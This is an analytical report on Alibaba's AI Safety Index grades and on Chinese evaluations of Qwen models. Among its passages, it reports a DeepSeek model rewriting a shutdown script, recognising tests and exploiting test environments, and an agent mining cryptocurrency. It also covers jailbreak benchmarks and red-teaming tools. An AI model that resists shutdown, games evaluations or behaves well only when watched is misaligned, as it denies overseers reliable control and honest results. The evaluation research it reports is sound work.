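In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the score behind every domain grade, but in July 2026 it published only the letters. Each of the 48 December letters matches its score rounded down. If the institute also rounded down in July, Alibaba's letters show roughly how far each of its scores moved.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score |
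|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D, 1.00 | F | Down by more than 0.30 |
| Current Harms | D+, 1.43 | C- | Up by 0.27 to 0.57 |
| Safety Frameworks | F, 0.55 | D- | Up by 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Existential Safety | F, 0.00 | F | The same, or up by less than 0.70 |
| Governance and Accountability | D+, 1.34 | D- | Down by 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Information Sharing | D+, 1.54 | D | Down by 0.24 to 0.54 |

A grade could change because the company itself changed, staff looked at a different model, the indicators or reviewers were different, or the reviewers marked more or less strictly. New indicators can explain only the change in Current Harms, because both indicators added in July were in that domain.

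The panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven when Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left and Robert Trager joined. The institute doesn't say who graded which domain, so outsiders can't tell which of Alibaba's grades the change affected.

### The three domains where Alibaba fell

For Alibaba's risk assessment, staff wrote "Not Mentioned" for Qwen3-Max on all six indicators in December 2025 and found nothing for Qwen 3.5 Max in July 2026. Both editions describe an F as "no credible assessment", so Alibaba's D in December arguably should already have been an F.

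Reviewers also seem to have graded this domain more strictly overall. Anthropic and OpenAI dropped from a B to a C+, and only Meta got a higher letter grade than before. One possible reason is that the July grading sheets included new laws from three US states that require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The Future of Life Institute told reviewers that these laws were background, but the laws may still have raised reviewers' expectations.

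In Governance and Accountability, staff had the same two main pieces of evidence both times, an old Code of Ethics and the 2021 dismissals, but the institute described the code differently. In December it said the code indicated "established channels for reporting concerns", but in July it said Alibaba had no clear whistleblowing channel. Anthropic had published its whistleblower policy in the meantime, which may have made Alibaba's code look worse by comparison, although reviewers were supposed to apply an absolute standard.

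Alibaba's record on Information Sharing also looks much the same. The company ignored the survey both times, and the ten indicators didn't change. In December, reviewers praised Alibaba for contributing to national AI safety standards and credited Chinese companies for being legally required to report incidents. The July findings for this domain don't repeat either point. Reviewers may have decided that obeying the law deserved less credit, but the institute doesn't explain the lower grade.

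DeepSeek, Z.ai and xAI also got lower letter grades in all three domains, while Meta got higher ones in all three. Meta had published a detailed safety report on its new model and answered the survey, which it hadn't done in December. The panel seems to have become less forgiving of missing evidence. If so, Alibaba's lower score mostly reflects stricter marking rather than worse conduct, but neither edition settles whether this is the case.

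### The domains where Alibaba rose or stayed the same

The best evidence of a real improvement is in Current Harms, where Qwen 3.6 Max did better than Qwen3-Max on the Center for AI Safety's tests and about the same on TrustLLM. There is no earlier HELM Safety result to compare with its top score in July.

Some of the rise may have come from the new indicator on serious incidents, because reviewers liked how Alibaba handled ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency. More lenient grading overall is a less likely explanation, because Meta and DeepSeek got lower letter grades in this domain while four companies got higher ones. Outsiders can't tell how much of Alibaba's rise came from the model and how much from the new indicator.

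In Safety Frameworks, Alibaba moved from an F to a D- without publishing a framework. In July, reviewers gave it some credit for having dedicated safety teams. In its December findings for this domain, the institute had mentioned a safety team only at Z.ai. Alibaba may have set up its teams after December, or the institute may have learned about them since. The rise could be as small as 0.15, so a slight change in the reviewers' opinions could also explain it.

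Alibaba scored 0.00 in Existential Safety in December, which means every reviewer who graded the domain gave it an F. The score couldn't have fallen in July, and it may have risen, since one reviewer could have given Alibaba a D without changing the overall F.

### What Alibaba did about the December advice

The institute's recommendations are a more direct guide to whether the company changed. In December 2025 it gave Alibaba five:

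- Publish a safety framework and a risk-assessment process, including basic evaluations of its models.
- Do better on benchmarks for truthfulness, fairness and safety.
- Establish and publicise a whistleblower policy.
- Share more information, for example by answering the survey.
- Consider signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

By July, Alibaba had made visible progress only on the benchmarks. The institute dropped its recommendation about them and instead praised Alibaba's "stronger-than-expected" results. It also dropped its advice about the survey and the EU code, though Alibaba had acted on neither.

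Alibaba's models therefore improved on some tests, while the company's published policies hardly changed. This summarizes those seven months better than the fall of 0.11, which combines gains in some domains with larger losses in others.

### How much the gaps between companies mean

In December 2025 Alibaba scored 0.98, a D-, and DeepSeek scored 1.02, a D. They scored the same in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. Alibaba led by 0.20 in governance, and DeepSeek led by 0.24 in Current Harms and 0.20 in Information Sharing.

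Alibaba was the only company with a D-, but it needed only 0.14 more points in total across the six domains to get a D as well. If three reviewers graded Current Harms, as the scores suggest, one of them could have closed that gap by raising Alibaba's grade in that domain by two steps, such as from a D to a C-.

The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba in July 2026 was even smaller, at 0.88 to 0.87. Alibaba's letters were the same as Z.ai's in five domains and better in governance, where it got a D- and Z.ai got an F. Z.ai still came fifth, ahead of Alibaba, on the unrounded scores. Comparing only the letters therefore gives the opposite order from comparing only the ranks, and neither order should affect a decision about which company to trust.

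The gap between Alibaba and the leaders is much harder to dismiss. In July, Alibaba was 1.14 points behind Google DeepMind, 1.41 behind OpenAI and 1.79 behind Anthropic. To catch Google DeepMind, it would have to gain an average of more than a full letter grade per domain. Alibaba also got a lower letter grade than all three in each of the six domains, so no reweighting of the domains would put it ahead of any of them.

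The comparison with Meta is less clear. Meta was 0.12 points ahead of Alibaba in December and 0.45 ahead in July. The institute describes Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba as the "next tier" after the leaders, above three companies with failing grades. But Alibaba's score is closer to xAI's 0.65 than to Meta's 1.32, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05.

According to The American Bazaar, the institute's Sabina Nong saw "two clusters of companies" in the December results, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in front and the other five behind. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute (2025) called those five "stragglers". Alibaba was clearly in the second group in both editions, which matters much more than its exact place within that group.

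### How press coverage can mislead

The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* (2025) had the most misleading headline. The Index mostly grades what companies do and publish, not how harmful their AI is. Even in Current Harms, the domain closest to the headline's claim, Alibaba came fifth of eight in December 2025, ahead of Meta, Z.ai and xAI.

The article itself describes the study more accurately, as an assessment of how companies manage catastrophic risks. The Independent also says that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades, which is true of Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Z.ai scored slightly higher than Meta.

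The headline of Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), published by *Fortune*, says that companies "like Meta, Deepseek, and Xai" got some of the worst possible grades on an "existential safety index". Existential safety is only one of the index's six domains. Alibaba came last overall and tied with DeepSeek for the lowest score in existential safety, but the headline doesn't mention it, so someone who read only the headline might think Alibaba had done better than the companies named.

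A high grade is just as easy to misread. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (July 2026) called Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". The experts had given Anthropic a C+ and compared it with only eight other companies. Alibaba ranked sixth of the nine, but nobody on the panel said it was the sixth-safest AI company in the world.

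Other coverage was more careful. The headline of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) includes both the best grade and its source. The news agency AFP, in Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), accurately called the Index a "semiannual safety ranking". But that term draws attention to the order of the companies, which is the least reliable part of the results near the bottom of the ranking.

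The Future of Life Institute itself encourages readers to focus on rank. The key findings in its full July report include Meta's rise from sixth to fourth, xAI's fall from fourth to seventh, and the statement that Mistral "scored dead last on safety". The institute doesn't mention that only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December.

### Alibaba's response

Alibaba doesn't appear to have responded publicly to either grade, although a statement in Chinese could have gone unnoticed abroad. When the December 2025 edition came out, Alibaba Cloud did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Neither did Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Z.ai or DeepSeek, so the silence is weak evidence about Alibaba in particular.

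Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety as its models became more capable. xAI sent an apparently automated reply: "Legacy media lies." Alibaba could have said more than either company by pointing to any test or policy the institute's staff had missed. Without such a reply, outsiders don't know whether Alibaba thinks the evidence about it is incomplete.

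## What Chinese-run assessments say about Qwen

Two Chinese organisations have tested Qwen models themselves, so their findings don't depend on Alibaba answering a survey or publishing a policy. Concordia AI, a safety group in Beijing, found in 2025 that the risk from new Qwen models had risen sharply and then fallen in three of the four areas it measures. CAICT, a government research institute, tested models that write computer code and rated at least five of nine Qwen models at medium or high risk.

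### What Concordia AI rates

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 with models from 15 developers, including Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform scores models, not companies, so it doesn't assess whether Alibaba has a safety framework, protects whistleblowers or would hold back a dangerous model.

The group also publishes *State of AI Safety in China*, a series of reports surveying the whole field. It announced the 2026 edition on July 14 in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. For one slide report on AI safety in China, Concordia AI collected Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI and described their subjects. It found strong work on making models robust, growing attention to dangers such as chemical and biological misuse, and less research on how the most advanced models work inside.

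The *State of AI Safety in China* reports also describe what companies do. These descriptions could help someone grade Alibaba, but they aren't grades, so they don't provide a second opinion on the company's D- in the AI Safety Index.

### How the Risk Index works

The platform started with four areas of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

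Concordia AI runs two kinds of benchmark in each area. One kind measures what the model can do and determines its Capability Score. In biology, for example, one benchmark tests how well a model finds mistakes in laboratory protocols, and four models did better on it than human experts in 2025. The other kind measures how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or tells the truth under pressure, and determines its Safety Score, where higher is better.

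The Risk Index goes up as a model becomes more capable and down as its safeguards improve. A weak model that answers every dangerous question could therefore have the same Risk Index as a much stronger model that refuses most of them.

This is a problem for anyone using the index to judge open-weight models, because people who download a Qwen model can train away its refusals while keeping its abilities. The Capability Score may be more informative about the worst case than the Risk Index, which gives the model credit for safeguards that someone may have removed.

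Concordia AI also identifies what it calls the "Risk Pareto Frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Take three invented models:

| Model | Capability Score | Safety Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | Yes |
| B | 60 | 50 | No, because A is more capable and less safe |
| C | 80 | 90 | Yes, because no model is more capable |

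Model C is on the frontier even though it has by far the best safeguards, so being on the frontier doesn't mean a model is badly protected. In 2025, most of the real models on the frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They had much higher Capability Scores than other models but about the same Safety Scores.

The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, also shows that safeguards were weak across the industry. The table gives results, scored out of 100, for all the models the platform tested.

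| Benchmark | What it measures | Models above 80 | Models with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 40% | 35% below 50 |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 15% | 35% below 20 |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry questions | 30% | 25% below 40 |
| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% | 20% below 60 |
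| MASK | Honesty | Four models | 30% below 50 |

The two biology benchmarks give quite different results for the same safeguards. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused reliably, compared with 15% on SOSBench-Bio. Any single Safety Score therefore depends a lot on which benchmarks the testers choose.

### Qwen's results

In the first report, Concordia AI grouped Qwen with DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. Over the previous year, all three model families' Risk Indices for cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical risks had spiked early and then declined. The report's summary doesn't include loss of control in this pattern, so it isn't evidence that Qwen improved in that area.

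OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low Risk Indices in all four areas throughout. The index rose sharply for xAI's Grok models in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biological risks.

The decline in Qwen's Risk Index probably reflects better safeguards, because developers rarely make their new models less capable. But Alibaba releases Qwen models in many sizes, and a small model can have a low Risk Index just because it can't do much. To tell which explanation is right, a reader would need to compare the Capability Scores and Safety Scores of similarly sized models.

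In the report, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject, so at least one Qwen model scored 80 or lower. Qwen's jailbreak defences were therefore less consistent than those of GPT and Claude, though possibly not by much.

A fall in the index for new models also doesn't remove any risk from the models behind the earlier spike, since Alibaba can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

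Concordia AI has since updated the platform. According to *AI Safety in China*, the report for the first quarter of 2026, released on May 29, found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated. That fits Qwen's 2025 results, where the reported declines were all in areas of misuse. On August 12, after version 2.0 launched, the group reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

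These are trends across many companies' models, and Qwen may not have followed them. In the 2025 report, the highest Risk Index of any model rose over a year by 31% in cyberattacks, 38% in biological risks and 17% in chemical risks. Qwen's index, however, was declining in all three by the end of that year. A severalfold rise in 2026 could similarly come from a few very capable models by other developers. Some of it could come from changes in how version 2.0 measures risk.

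The trend across a model family is a poor guide to any one model. Someone planning to use a Qwen model should look for that exact version on the interactive platform and check its Capability Score and Safety Score separately.

### How much guardrails change the result

A model's score also depends on its guardrails, which are protections a company adds to the service people use to access the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model privately doesn't get these protections automatically.

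Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation, which covers the platform's four areas plus harmful manipulation. The testers evaluated the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with DeepSeek's previous version and models from Z.ai, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, but not with any Qwen model.

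Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biological risks. In one set of tests, guardrails also reduced how often the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down, from 40% of relevant cases to 12%.

Concordia AI found that the model was less capable of causing harm in every area than the best open-weight and closed models, but warned that this doesn't necessarily make it safer to deploy. Although that model's results don't apply to Qwen, the distinction between capability for harm and safety in deployment does. Alibaba offers business customers a filter for harmful content. A Qwen model running behind that filter could be much harder to misuse than the same model on someone's own server, and a single score for Qwen would hide that difference.

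### What CAICT tested

CAICT comes under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. *AI Safety in China* describes it as central to setting the country's AI standards, evaluating models and organising companies' safety commitments. CAICT has much more official standing than Concordia AI, and its opinion of a Chinese model could matter more to Chinese customers.

CAICT published its ratings of 15 models in July 2025 and the full results that November. All 15 were open-source models for writing and handling code: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. The ratings therefore don't cover Alibaba's closed flagship models, or how Qwen answers questions about biology, medicine or politics.

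The tests covered malfunction, such as a model inventing facts or writing faulty code, and misuse, such as a model helping someone write malicious software. A poor rating could therefore partly reflect unreliable code, which is a problem for customers but a different one from helping an attacker.

CAICT tested three kinds of task. The results below are totals or averages for the models as a group.

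| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Turning a written request into code | Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts; 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes |
| Rewriting existing code | Models resisted malicious requests 53.7% of the time |
| Explaining code in words | Models made errors, but CAICT considered the potential for misuse lower |

The models refused less than 40% of the time under more advanced attacks on their safeguards, a poor result for software that anyone can download. CAICT rated the group as medium risk overall.

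### What the anonymous results mean for Alibaba

ChinAI notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results it published, so the ratings show only that between five and nine of the Qwen models were at medium or high risk. Of the two high-risk models, both, one or neither could be Qwen models.

The average scores are even less informative. The published average of 53.7% for resisting malicious rewriting is consistent with either a very poor result for Alibaba or a good one. Assuming it is a simple average of the 15 models, the Qwen models averaged about 23% if the six models from Z.ai and DeepSeek resisted every time, and about 90% if those six never resisted, though neither extreme is likely.

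Customers therefore can't use the ratings to choose among Qwen models. The ratings also put little pressure on Alibaba, which can publicly assume that the high-risk models are a competitor's. Anonymity may have made it easier for CAICT to publish bad results, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which it didn't name, produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to provoke it. Alibaba released reasoning models that year, but so did several of its competitors, so the model may not be a Qwen model.

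The 15 models also include no foreign ones, so the results don't show whether Qwen was more or less risky than models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Alibaba has released several generations of models since the July 2025 ratings, so they are weak evidence of how its current models handle code.

The 2026 round could be more useful, because CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. If it names the models, customers can see how particular Qwen versions did. But a company can choose which products to register, so a list of certified models could leave out the ones most likely to fail.

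### The limits of public benchmarks

Many of the benchmarks in Concordia AI's first report are public, including the tests of cyberattack knowledge and jailbreak resistance. Other researchers can easily repeat public tests, but the questions can end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident when a developer collects text from the web.

If a model has seen a capability benchmark's questions in training, it will look more able than it is, and its Risk Index will be too high. The index will be too low if the model has learned to refuse the exact requests in a safety benchmark, because it will look better protected than it is. Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much Qwen 3's training data overlaps with these benchmarks, so outsiders can't correct for either error.

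Testers can reduce this problem by keeping their questions secret. Gray Swan, an American security company, writes its own benchmarks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. But outsiders then have to trust the questions without seeing most of them. Checking benchmarks for contamination, as Concordia AI did in its DeepSeek evaluation, is a reasonable compromise.

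In that evaluation, the DeepSeek model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, especially in the shutdown-resistance tests, so Concordia AI advises caution about those results. The model also sometimes searched for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem normally. Qwen models could do the same, and a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would get a Safety Score that overstates how safe it is.

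Simple tests can also exaggerate danger. Researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and two other Chinese institutions built PACEbench, a more realistic cyberattack benchmark covered by *AI Safety in China*. Seven leading models could exploit some individual weaknesses, but they did much worse in complex networks, and none got past real defences such as a web firewall. CAICT's finding that people could get working attack code from the models is still serious, but such code is only part of a successful attack. The PACEbench results are from 2025, and models have become much better at hacking since.

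*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) includes Qwen3-VL, which works with both images and text. It criticises existing evaluations for often covering only one kind of input, a narrow class of attacks or a few categories of risk. CAICT's coding tests fit that description, so a good result in them wouldn't show that a Qwen model is safe when a user uploads a picture.

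### How independent the testers are

Concordia AI now earns money from DeepSeek, whose models it also scores. The terms of the DeepSeek evaluation limit the conflict of interest. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, the two sides agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to change or veto the findings. The published results include many that DeepSeek might have preferred to leave out. Still, a group that hopes for more such work has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, including Alibaba.

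The group also works closely with institutions backed by the Chinese state. It developed a risk-management framework with one of them, Shanghai AI Lab, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests based on the framework and sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. No model had crossed a red line by July 2025, a reassuring result that is now well out of date.

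Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says the conference has strong political backing, and the Chinese premier gave the opening remarks in 2025. President Xi Jinping attended in 2026. An organisation that depends on access to such events might hesitate to embarrass Alibaba, one of China's most important technology companies.

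The results, however, give little sign that Concordia AI wanted to flatter Chinese developers. In its first report, it found that the two safest model families over the past year were American, and it reported a steep rise in biological risk for Tencent, another of China's largest technology companies.

CAICT is closer to both the state and the industry. Its parent ministry is responsible for developing China's technology industry and for regulating parts of it. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, presents safety as a condition for the industry's lasting growth and aims to give companies a practical framework. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, which discusses the same report, the report's four authors came from CAICT and its parent ministry, from the ministry that runs the police, and from the AI Industry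 Alliance, which helps CAICT recruit companies for its tests.

CAICT's staff have also worked directly with Alibaba. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presented a benchmark of short factual questions about safety. Nine of its 12 authors worked at Alibaba and two at CAICT. In a separate project, CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories. This time, the published result named the model.

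Testers often need help from developers, and joint research doesn't prove that CAICT went easy on Qwen. At least five poor or middling ratings suggest that it didn't. But CAICT's independence would be easier to judge if it named the models it rates and disclosed its work with their developers alongside the results.

CAICT's choice of tests also reflects official priorities. Its November 2025 report ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because CAICT considered the danger severe but unlikely in the near term. *AI Safety in China* called it surprising that the report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. CAICT's comparison of benchmarks found that Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. A Qwen model with a good CAICT rating may therefore never have undergone the tests that matter most in the AI Safety Index.

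The range of CAICT's tests has varied as well. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included questions to test models for power-seeking and hostility to humanity, while the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as fact. Jeff Ding of ChinAI took this as a sign that the programme was shrinking, but later corrected himself because he had missed the coding tests. CAICT's results from different dates can be compared only if the tests measured the same thing.

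### Model tests beside company grades

Anthropic and OpenAI did well in both the company grades and the model tests. They came first and second in the December 2025 AI Safety Index, and their models had consistently low Risk Indices in Concordia AI's report from the same year. This is some evidence that companies with better published practices also release better-protected models. However, these are only two companies, and both have a lot of money to spend on both policies and safeguards.

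Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored within 0.19 points of each other in the December 2025 Index, but Concordia AI's model tests found that Qwen's and DeepSeek's risks were falling in three areas while Grok's was rising sharply in a fourth. A customer choosing between these models would learn more from these trends than from the companies' order in the Index.

But the tests can't show what happened inside Alibaba, which released the Qwen models that caused the early spike in risk. The company may have found the problem in testing and released the models anyway, or it may never have tested for it. The later decline could come from a deliberate safety programme or be a side effect of other improvements. These possibilities have very different implications for the next model. The Future of Life Institute tries to find out which are true by asking about a company's testing, thresholds and decisions.

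Alibaba could commission an evaluation like DeepSeek's. This would give customers detailed results for a named Qwen model, with and without guardrails, and give the Index's reviewers evidence of outside testing, where the grading sheet now has none. If the "0813" in the name of DeepSeek's model stands for August 13, the report came out more than three months after that version. But for an open-weight Qwen model, Alibaba would need the results before release, while it could still decide not to release the weights.

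## Do the criteria suit a Chinese company?

The AI Safety Index puts Alibaba at a small disadvantage as a Chinese company. Correcting generously for this would raise its July 2026 score from 0.87 to about 1.0, the boundary between a D- and a D. Complaints about this are still worth taking seriously, because a Chinese company can leave an entry blank for different reasons than an American one.

### Filings instead of published promises

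American developers mostly wrote and published their own safety policies, in some cases years before any law required it, while Chinese developers work mainly under state rules. According to a briefing the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers, AI companies in China must register their algorithms, assess the security of a service before release, label AI-generated content and record where their training data came from. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or have it removed from app stores.

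A company in that position has good reason to write for its regulator before the public. But none of the Index's 37 indicators covers whether a company has filed a security assessment. Alibaba could therefore do a lot of compulsory work without affecting its grade, while an American company gets credit for a policy it chose to publish. The institute accepts part of this argument. It told reviewers that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things.

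Several indicators also depend on schemes that started outside China. In the Information Sharing domain, reviewers consider whether a company reported to the G7, signed the EU's code of practice and joined the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit. China isn't in the G7 or the EU. The domain has no matching indicator for Chinese schemes, although Alibaba has joined one.

This imbalance is real, but it gives Alibaba a good excuse only for the G7 scheme. American companies have signed the EU code, and three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

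### The briefing for reviewers

The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for these differences by explaining five layers of Chinese rules to its reviewers.

| Layer | Example | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| National binding rules | 2023 measures on generative AI; 2025 measures on labelling | Fines, suspension, lawsuits or prosecution |
| Local binding rules | Shanghai and Shenzhen AI regulations of 2022 | Mainly the loss of subsidies, tax benefits or computing vouchers |
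| Voluntary technical standards | Basic security requirements for generative AI | No direct penalty, but regulators use the standards to judge compliance with binding rules |
| Draft rules and standards | Shanghai draft standard on testing models that handle text, images and sound | Nothing yet, though drafts indicate what may become compulsory |
| Policy guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0; leaders' speeches | No legal penalty, but possible loss of state support |

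The third layer is the easiest for a foreign reader to misjudge. A Chinese standard can be voluntary on paper but close to compulsory in practice, because regulators use it in an official assessment that a company may fail if it ignores the standard. A reviewer who treats such a standard like an American company's optional pledge would give it too little weight.

Staff then noted in the grading sheets which layers mattered for each domain. They found binding duties on privacy and labelling for Current Harms. For Existential Safety, they found only guidance and speeches, such as Premier Li Qiang's statement that AI must remain a tool under human control.

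The briefing contradicts itself about China's national standards. In the Risk Assessment sheet, staff wrote that no national standard, mandatory or recommended, explicitly covers severe risks from advanced AI. In the Safety Frameworks sheet, they described a recommended national standard on risk management that lists loss of control and the development of chemical and biological weapons as sources of risk. The standard isn't binding, so reviewers won't miss a legal duty because of the mistake, but it could leave them unsure what China expects of Alibaba.

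The local rules also help little here. In these two sheets, staff discussed Shanghai's and Shenzhen's regulations but noted that neither applies to Alibaba, which is based in Zhejiang province. The briefing mentions comparable rules in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, but doesn't explain what they require.

The institute also didn't tell reviewers how much credit to give for any of this. They could treat the briefing as important context or ignore it, and outsiders can't tell which they did.

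### Credit for obeying the law

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Alibaba's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership", and used the same words for Z.ai and DeepSeek. If that is true, China's rules raised Alibaba's grade, which is the opposite of what critics of the Index would expect.

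The scores are consistent with reviewers becoming less generous about legal compliance. Between the two editions, the three Chinese companies lost an average of 0.30 points, compared with 0.08 for the five American-owned ones. All three Chinese companies' grades also fell in Information Sharing, the domain that includes incident reporting. But xAI lost 0.52 points overall, and its grade in that domain fell as far as DeepSeek's, so stricter marking of missing evidence could explain the pattern equally well.

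There is a good argument for discounting legal compliance. Alibaba's compliance with a labelling rule is little evidence of how it would handle a danger that no regulator has thought of.

However, the discount should apply to every company. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of those companies had frameworks long before the laws, so they deserve credit for acting early. But if a Western company gets full marks for a document the law now requires, a Chinese company should get the same treatment for a legal duty it demonstrably meets.

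### The pledges by 17 Chinese companies

The closest Chinese equivalent to the Seoul commitments is a set of safety commitments launched by China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. Seventeen companies endorsed them on December 24, 2024. According to Concordia AI, these included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and the company now called Z.ai.

The companies promised to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's development. They agreed to fund dedicated safety teams, test their own models for weaknesses that attackers could exploit, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open with outsiders. They also promised to research the safety of advanced AI, especially AI agents and robots.

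CAICT then asked the companies for details by March 15, 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and encouraged companies to share their own methods for evaluating risk. Concordia AI saw this follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious, although the commitments have no binding enforcement.

If Alibaba answered CAICT, it has already written down some of what the Index's reviewers wanted to know, but it sent those answers to a government institute, where neither reviewers nor customers could read them. This is probably the best example of how the two systems differ, since a Chinese company can be fairly open with the state and still seem secretive to outsiders.

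The pledges counted for very little in the July grades, but not because they were Chinese. Staff at the Future of Life Institute marked both the pledges and the Seoul commitments that Mistral signed as "just for reference", and Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F in Safety Frameworks.

Under Information Sharing, a company could earn credit for signing the Seoul commitments, but no indicator covered the Chinese ones. Concordia AI found the two sets of commitments similar on transparency and basic safety research, though the Seoul text put more emphasis on thresholds for critical risks. That emphasis justifies giving more credit for the Seoul commitments, but not leaving the Chinese ones out.

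The omission had little effect on Alibaba's score. If reviewers weighted the domain's ten indicators equally and gave Alibaba an F on the Seoul one, accepting the Chinese pledges as a full substitute and raising that grade to an A would have added 0.4 to its domain score and about 0.07 to its overall score.

### Did the institute miss evidence in Chinese?

Alibaba has published at least one substantial account of its safety work. In April 2025 it released a chapter on safety and governance as part of a seven-part report on large language models, written with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a standards body under the industry ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) describes what the company disclosed:

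- **Training.** Alibaba trains its models on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. It adapts the data to Chinese regulations and culture, and logs the work of the people who label it.
- **Testing before release.** Its staff attack the models on an internal platform called Moyu, which simulates real use. A second tool, RedChain, generates attacks automatically, including attacks in several languages or spread over several messages.
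- **Filtering in use.** For common sensitive questions, the system can give an answer approved in advance. Otherwise it screens both the user's question and the model's reply.
- **Oversight of applications.** Alibaba assigns each use of its models a risk level based on the industry, the audience, the technology and the ethical issues. It gives riskier uses more oversight.

None of this appears in the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets for Risk Assessment, Current Harms or Safety Frameworks. The report may have influenced reviewers in another way. The institute credits Alibaba with a safety strategy that spans the Qwen team and the company's security team, which isn't in these three sheets either. But the Safety Frameworks entry for Alibaba that reviewers were given consisted almost entirely of the industry pledges, when it could have described the company's own procedures.

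Language doesn't fully explain the gap. The institute's staff used Chinese sources, including a notice in which a state cybersecurity centre accused Z.ai's chatbot of collecting too much user data. They could have found the Alibaba report through Concordia AI's English summary, which came out about a year before they stopped collecting evidence. Alibaba could also have told them about the report by answering the survey.

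The report would have helped least in Risk Assessment, where the entries on biological weapons and scheming would still have been blank. Concordia AI called the report a rare look inside a major Chinese developer, but found that Alibaba focused on compliance with Chinese rules and didn't discuss catastrophic risks. The report also came out well before Qwen 3.5 Max, the model that staff assessed.

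The report was more relevant to Safety Frameworks. Staff wrote "Not applicable" for how Alibaba looks for unknown risks, but Alibaba's attacks on its own models are at least a partial answer. Its risk levels are a simple version of the thresholds reviewers wanted, though Alibaba bases them on how people use a model, not on what the model can do. A reviewer might reasonably have raised the grade from a D- to a D+. That would have added between 0.05 and 0.10 to the overall score, which was 0.13 short of a D.

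Reviewers would also have had reason to be sceptical. Alibaba argued in the report that open models may need licences with stricter limits on use than ordinary open-source software, but it released Qwen 3 the same year under a licence with no such limits.

### Chinese authorities name the same dangers

Defenders of the Index can point out that China's rules don't fill the largest gap in Alibaba's record. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule that requires companies to assess severe risks from advanced AI. A duty to report to the government therefore can't explain why Alibaba's record lacks tests for biological weapons. Alibaba may send such results voluntarily, but no known rule requires it to.

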